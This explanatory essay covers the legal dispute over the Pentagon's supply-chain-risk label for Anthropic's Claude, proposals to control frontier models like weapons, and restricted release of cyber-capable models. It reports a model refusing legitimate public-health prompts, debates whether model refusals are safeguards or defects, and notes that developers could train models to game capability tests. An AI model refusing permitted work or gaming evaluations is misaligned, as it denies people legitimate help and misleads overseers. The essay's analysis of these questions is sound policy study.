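The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The order, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

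Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its main passages. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The 2018 law applies when someone, whoever it is, might manipulate how a product is built or runs and thereby deny the customer its use.
2. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves by training each new version.
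3. The department will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
4. Anthropic had refused to allow some lawful uses, so the department had grounds to fear that Claude would one day fail to perform them.
5. Anthropic's good intentions make no difference, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This answers Anthropic's main technical defence, that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". On the majority's reading, neither is required, because training the next model is enough.

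The third step of the argument is the most practical. The department can keep an old version as long as it likes, but an army that froze its software in 2026 would soon fall behind. The department can also test each new version and reject a bad one, but if its systems depended on Claude, rejecting several in a row would leave it with an outdated model or none.

The second step is too broad, because every developer of a large language model trains its model's behaviour, including any company that replaces Anthropic. If training is manipulation, only the department's judgment of how likely a supplier is to deny it something separates a dangerous supplier from a safe one. The majority gave the department wide latitude in making that judgment. It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every use of Claude by every contractor, whereas Lin had found that failing to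 discuss any alternatives was unlawful under § 3252.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

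Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that Henderson argued Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is evidently a mistake, since Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) confirms that she found the statute did not authorise the exclusion and therefore did not decide the free-speech question.

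In ordinary English, "manipulate" can imply deception, as with a manipulative colleague, or not, as when a pilot manipulates the controls. Henderson's reading seems better for this law, because the majority's covers any deliberate change that denies a function, which makes narrower verbs in the list, such as "sabotage", nearly redundant. The majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted a wider law. But Congress could have widened the range of people covered without widening the range of acts.

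The two rulings are compatible on the definitions alone. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252.

### Did the department punish speech?

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion.

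Katsas relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it the $200 million agreement. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, but negotiations continued. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

Lin used the same history differently. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened a designation after newspapers reported the dispute, and he announced it the day after Amodei's public refusal.

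Timing cannot show whether the restrictions or the advocacy prompted the exclusion, because the department had long tolerated both. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and it suggests mixed motives. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service, and grew further as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When motives are mixed, much depends on which side has to prove what. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have taken the same action without that speech.

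Lin was also judging more than the department's removal of the product from its own systems. A contract dispute can explain that removal, but not why Trump banned the product at civilian agencies or why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the danger. Yet the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept that term. The best way to reconcile the two is to treat the refusal as evidence of how Anthropic might train future models. That evidence is weak, since a company that planned to sabotage its models would have had good reason to accept the term.

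### Notice and the rehearing petition

The courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have been heard. Lin held that it should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, partly because it could have quickly corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic afterwards. The department sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth declined to reconsider on 3 June.

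Since September, Claude has therefore been a supply chain risk under one law but not the other. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors supply to it. Lin's ruling still prevents civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's ban, but each agency can lawfully decide to end its own contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it mainly argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026) supports the request on different grounds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

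The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and even a successful petition would only reopen the question.

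### Safeguard or defect?

The America First Policy Institute supports the government. In its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that equipment that may refuse a lawful order is defective for a soldier, whatever the maker's reasons. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a government that uses AI badly but not the head of a private company.

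Anthropic can answer that a developer knows best where its model fails. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes is not sabotaging a customer who wants to lift twelve. If the customer could have the manufacturer labelled a security threat for stating that limit, other manufacturers might keep quiet about theirs, which would make cranes more dangerous. The comparison fits the restriction on autonomous weapons well, but it fits the one on surveillance less well, because Anthropic was also objecting to a use that its model might be able to handle.

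Whether a model's limit is a safeguard or a defect can depend on the user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Refusing to discuss dangerous pathogens with strangers probably makes a model safer for the public, but an agency that fights epidemics may need the answers. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason for distrust, although nothing in the evidence suggests the agency was dissatisfied with the solution.

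Most of the rules on AI behaviour in other laws assume that developers should build limits into their models. Trump's directive of June 2026 likewise requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is "steerable, and controllable". Neither the rules nor the directive settles who should steer a model when its developer and the military want different things. An alignment requirement could not settle this either, because Anthropic and the department had different intentions for the same model.

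It is more useful to judge a limit by whether it is disclosed than by whether the army likes it. Commanders who know about a refusal in advance can plan around it or buy another product. If it first appears during a mission, they have had no chance to plan for it, even if the developer meant well. Henderson's reading of the law distinguishes disclosed limits from hidden ones, but the majority's does not.

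The department could also write the distinction into its contracts. It already tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. It could require every supplier to list the military tasks it has trained a model to refuse, and to add any new refusals to the list before delivery. Suppliers would also have to support the old version until the new one passes the department's tests.

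## Proposals to treat the most capable models as weapons

A general-purpose model is not legally a weapon just because it is very capable. Munitions lists mostly classify items by whether they were designed for military use, and the UN's working definition requires an actual weapon with the software attached. Some researchers nevertheless want governments to handle the strongest models much as they handle nuclear weapons. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government restricted a few models in ways that partly resemble this approach.

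### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal comes from an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the present AI chief of Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence (in the technical sense, not the White House's) before it could succeed. Every government can foresee this, so none should expect to gain much by racing ahead. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

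The threats escalate roughly like this:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. The state damages it covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt a training run.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply.
4. It bombs them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, to keep sabotage from turning into war.

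Despite its name, MAIM resembles Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor more than it resembles nuclear deterrence. It threatens a state that is still building a capability, rather than one that has already attacked, as mutual assured destruction does. Iraq responded to the bombing by putting much more effort into a secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

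*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If data centres became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, so better computer security could make the stand-off more dangerous. This is in tension with the rest of the strategy, which calls for developers to protect their models from theft. A data centre could in theory keep out a criminal gang while remaining vulnerable to a superpower, but engineers cannot reliably aim for that level of security.

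Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make such threats stable. That is a fair answer to people who find the idea distasteful, but a weaker one to doubts about the forecast itself, which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks down into three claims and two conclusions. A government would have to believe that a rival's AI threatened its survival, notice in time, and trust that the rival would not retaliate. It might easily fail to notice in time, because a training run that is about to produce an extraordinarily capable model looks much like any other from outside.

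### Chips as uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for great powers and non-proliferation for terrorists and other small groups, which have no data centres to bomb. Governments would track AI chips as they do enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, a record of each resale and inspections to check that the chips are where the owner claims. Chips could also confirm their own location and stop working if moved without permission.

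Developers would have to protect model weights from theft and train models to refuse dangerous requests, while verified customers such as virologists could get fuller access. Refusal training and verified access are the closest the strategy comes to an alignment requirement. Under the strategy, developers also should not publish the weights of any model that can give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction.

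Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies: leaving developers alone, agreeing to a voluntary moratorium, and starting an American project to reach superintelligence first. They think the moratorium would be too hard to verify and the American project would provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

### A global limit on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could verify a moratorium if they built controls into the hardware. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The paper uses the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models, though Wassenaar is an odd choice because it has no inspectors.

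Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above an agreed number of operations. Chips would stop at a set limit, or need a fresh licence code to keep working. Some would connect only to a fixed group of other chips, to prevent anyone from assembling larger clusters. A global registry would record who owned each chip, and governments would limit production. The paper compares enforcement to income tax, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors look for cheats afterwards.

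Choosing the limit on training compute is the hard part. One figure mentioned is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone can download, took nearly four times as many to train. A limit at that level would ban the training of models weaker than those already in circulation.

Any fixed limit also loses its force as developers become more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years:

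10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24

Governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth just to keep out the same models, and each cut would subject more small companies and universities to it. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the limit must move, and suggest deciding when to move it by testing models' abilities broadly. They don't want such tests to trigger the pause directly, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of.

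Like the export rules on chips, a compute limit takes no account of how a model behaves.

### Classifying by intent and capability

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the focus on compute is a mistake. It says American policy never defined the "weaponisation" it was meant to prevent, so policymakers gradually came to treat the number of operations as a substitute for the danger. The paper also argues that a number with no stated purpose is easy to bargain away, and it explains the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule and the sale of H200 chips to China in this way.

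Their best evidence comes from small models. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Models trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Any compute threshold would be far too high to cover these systems.

They would instead classify a system as a weapon if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that someone is intentionally using it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make such things materially easier. The second is that it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. "Immediate" allows for small changes but not large ones, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets is not a weapon.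 The vehicle-finding model, which needs little or no adaptation to find army trucks, might well be one, even on a computer in a city's traffic office.

Gupta and Reddie base this definition on the laws of war, under which means of warfare are judged by their effects. But Article 36 requires a review by the state that wants to use a weapon, not by the company that made the software, so the definition needs new institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write tests, and researchers would run them in a secure government computing facility. For example, a test of hacking ability would measure how often and how quickly a model produces working attacks on deliberately flawed software, instead of asking it questions about hacking. Chip makers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they got an export licence. If someone managed a dangerous task on mid-range chips,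 the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

Testing models is a better way to find dangerous systems than counting operations, and it would catch the small ones. Its weakness is that "asymmetric advantage" is a broad criterion, which Gupta and Reddie extend to intelligence analysis and logistics. Almost any good software gives an army some advantage, so the results would depend heavily on where the testers drew the line. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could train models to do well on the tests and that access to the testing facility could itself become a privilege. The tests would also measure what a model can do for someone with bad intentions, not whether it stays within its operator's limits.

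### How far the nuclear comparison goes

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Reactors and enrichment plants are large, and test explosions shake the ground | Training needs a large cluster, but running a finished model needs far fewer chips |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Civilian value | Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb | The same weights can repair software or attack it |
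| Verification | Inspectors weigh and sample the material | Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily see what they are computing |

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors can judge how much a missing kilogram matters. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

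The comparison therefore works fairly well for chips and badly for weights. It also fits poorly with the bargain behind the nuclear treaty. States that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear power, which was possible because a country can run power stations without building bombs. With frontier models, the dangerous product and the useful one are often the same file. The closest equivalent would be to keep the weights at home and sell foreigners access over the internet, as a country might supply reactor fuel without sharing its enrichment plants. Such a deal is attractive only if the supply is reliable, and American policy in June 2026 gave foreign customers reason to doubt it.

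### Restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it described as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, the first it had published for a model without a commercial release. Anthropic gave access to the members of its *Project Glasswing*, a programme meant to give defenders of important software a "head start" on attackers. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model.

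The public waited about two months for a comparable model. On 9 June Anthropic released two products, which its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5, released to everyone, had safeguards that passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5, available to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, had some of the safeguards removed.

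Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, Mythos would probably be a weapon, because a system that can produce attacks on unknown flaws qualifies regardless of its maker's intent. Fable is harder to classify. A customer cannot easily use its dangerous abilities, but a thief who stole the weights would have the same model as Mythos users, without the software that diverts risky questions.

#### Export controls for 18 days

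On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Because it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

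The order went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted use over the internet. It was also based on what two particular models could do, not on how much compute had gone into them. It still used the tools for controlling dual-use goods, which were enough to make the models unavailable overnight without anyone declaring them weapons.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In its usual technical sense, alignment means that a model follows its developer's intentions, which is separate from whether it serves American interests. Anthropic later announced closer cooperation with the government on testing before release, information sharing and research. No statute required this, but the company had good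 reason to cooperate after losing its two best products for 18 days.

#### Wider access

Anthropic then widened access to Mythos in stages. In August it built Mythos 5 into a security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. Since 9 November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for the newest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI similarly released its Astra model broadly but at first reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

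These arrangements look more like the rules for prescription medicine than nuclear non-proliferation. The company expects the dangerous product to spread, but it checks who gets it and tries to make good use of the first months. Unlike a pharmacist, the company mostly sets the rules itself.

### The withheld cryptographic findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to keep some results secret. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), they disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not name any algorithm or publish their methods.

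The companies had not always been so cautious. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), even welcomed the timing, because the world is now choosing the algorithms that will replace the old ones, and public attacks show which candidates deserve trust. The December weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, which probably explains why the companies chose secrecy.

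It is somewhat unclear how urgent the danger is. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a National Security Agency notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies said in a notice the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if an attack is possible but still difficult or expensive.

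American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The companies described their own secrecy as a matter of consultation, not legal duty. It probably will not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they note that "American labs are not the only research labs". A foreign laboratory with a strong enough model could find such weaknesses itself, without a leak.

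Secrecy can still allow time to replace the vulnerable systems. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which use different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have also set themselves an alignment requirement, and are adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The government licensed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but now wants everyone to adopt stronger encryption as fast as possible.

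### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose controlling AI like nuclear weapons. They argue that non-proliferation works only if few people can get the technology, but the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. Enforcement would therefore have to become steadily more intrusive. Non-proliferation would also concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single leak or failure could do enormous damage.

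They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand misuse, whoever has the models. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write will be used for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check the sender and the links. They would therefore put most defences close to the point of attack, in patched software, bank checks and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

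In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine AI's effects, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

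One objection is that institutions may not change fast enough. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that operators of critical infrastructure often take a long time to install fixes. A water company that needs a year to update its pumps gets little protection when someone else finds and fixes a flaw. The signatories have an interest in selling defensive AI, but they are also well placed to know what their models can do.

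The letter itself, however, calls for stronger defences, as Kapoor and colleagues do. In cybersecurity, restricting access and strengthening defences work quite well together. Project Glasswing temporarily withheld a model from most people so that a few could use it to repair software. The delay would have achieved little without those repairs, which will go on protecting users after attackers have equally good models.

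Resilience works less well against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines take months to develop and produce even when all goes well. If a model really could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, even a year's delay before anyone published its weights could be very valuable. The case for non-proliferation is strongest where fixes are slow and the harm is very large, and probably few capabilities meet both conditions.

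### Do weapon comparisons change opinion or policy?

Calling AI a weapon or its development a race might also influence what governments do, whether or not the comparison is accurate. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested part of this in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Respondents read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged America to stay ahead, the second warned of a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

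People who had read the plain warning agreed significantly more with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI. But many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. Across the whole experiment, answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

The arms-race frame can also increase support for building weapons. Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reported two experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Campaigners who compare AI with nuclear weapons to restrain it may therefore persuade some listeners that their own country needs to get it first.

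*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias. Participants remained much more concerned about the present problems throughout.

In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same decision-making software to different people as "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or a "computer program", among other terms. The choice among these more ordinary terms also affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it.

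These experiments all measured questionnaire answers, and none tracked a law, a budget or a vote. The evidence on policy is mostly historical. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases, many from internet law, in which the choice of analogy influenced regulation. These cases are suggestive, but a judge or minister may choose an analogy to justify a decision already made. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) adds a reason for caution from political theory. Politicians who present a commercial technology as a security threat succeed only if their audience accepts the claim, and companies that profit from the technology often don't.

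Research shows that descriptions of AI can change opinions, at least briefly, but it has not isolated their effect on policy. Researchers could test this better by giving legislators or their staff differently worded briefings on the same bill and recording which amendments they support.
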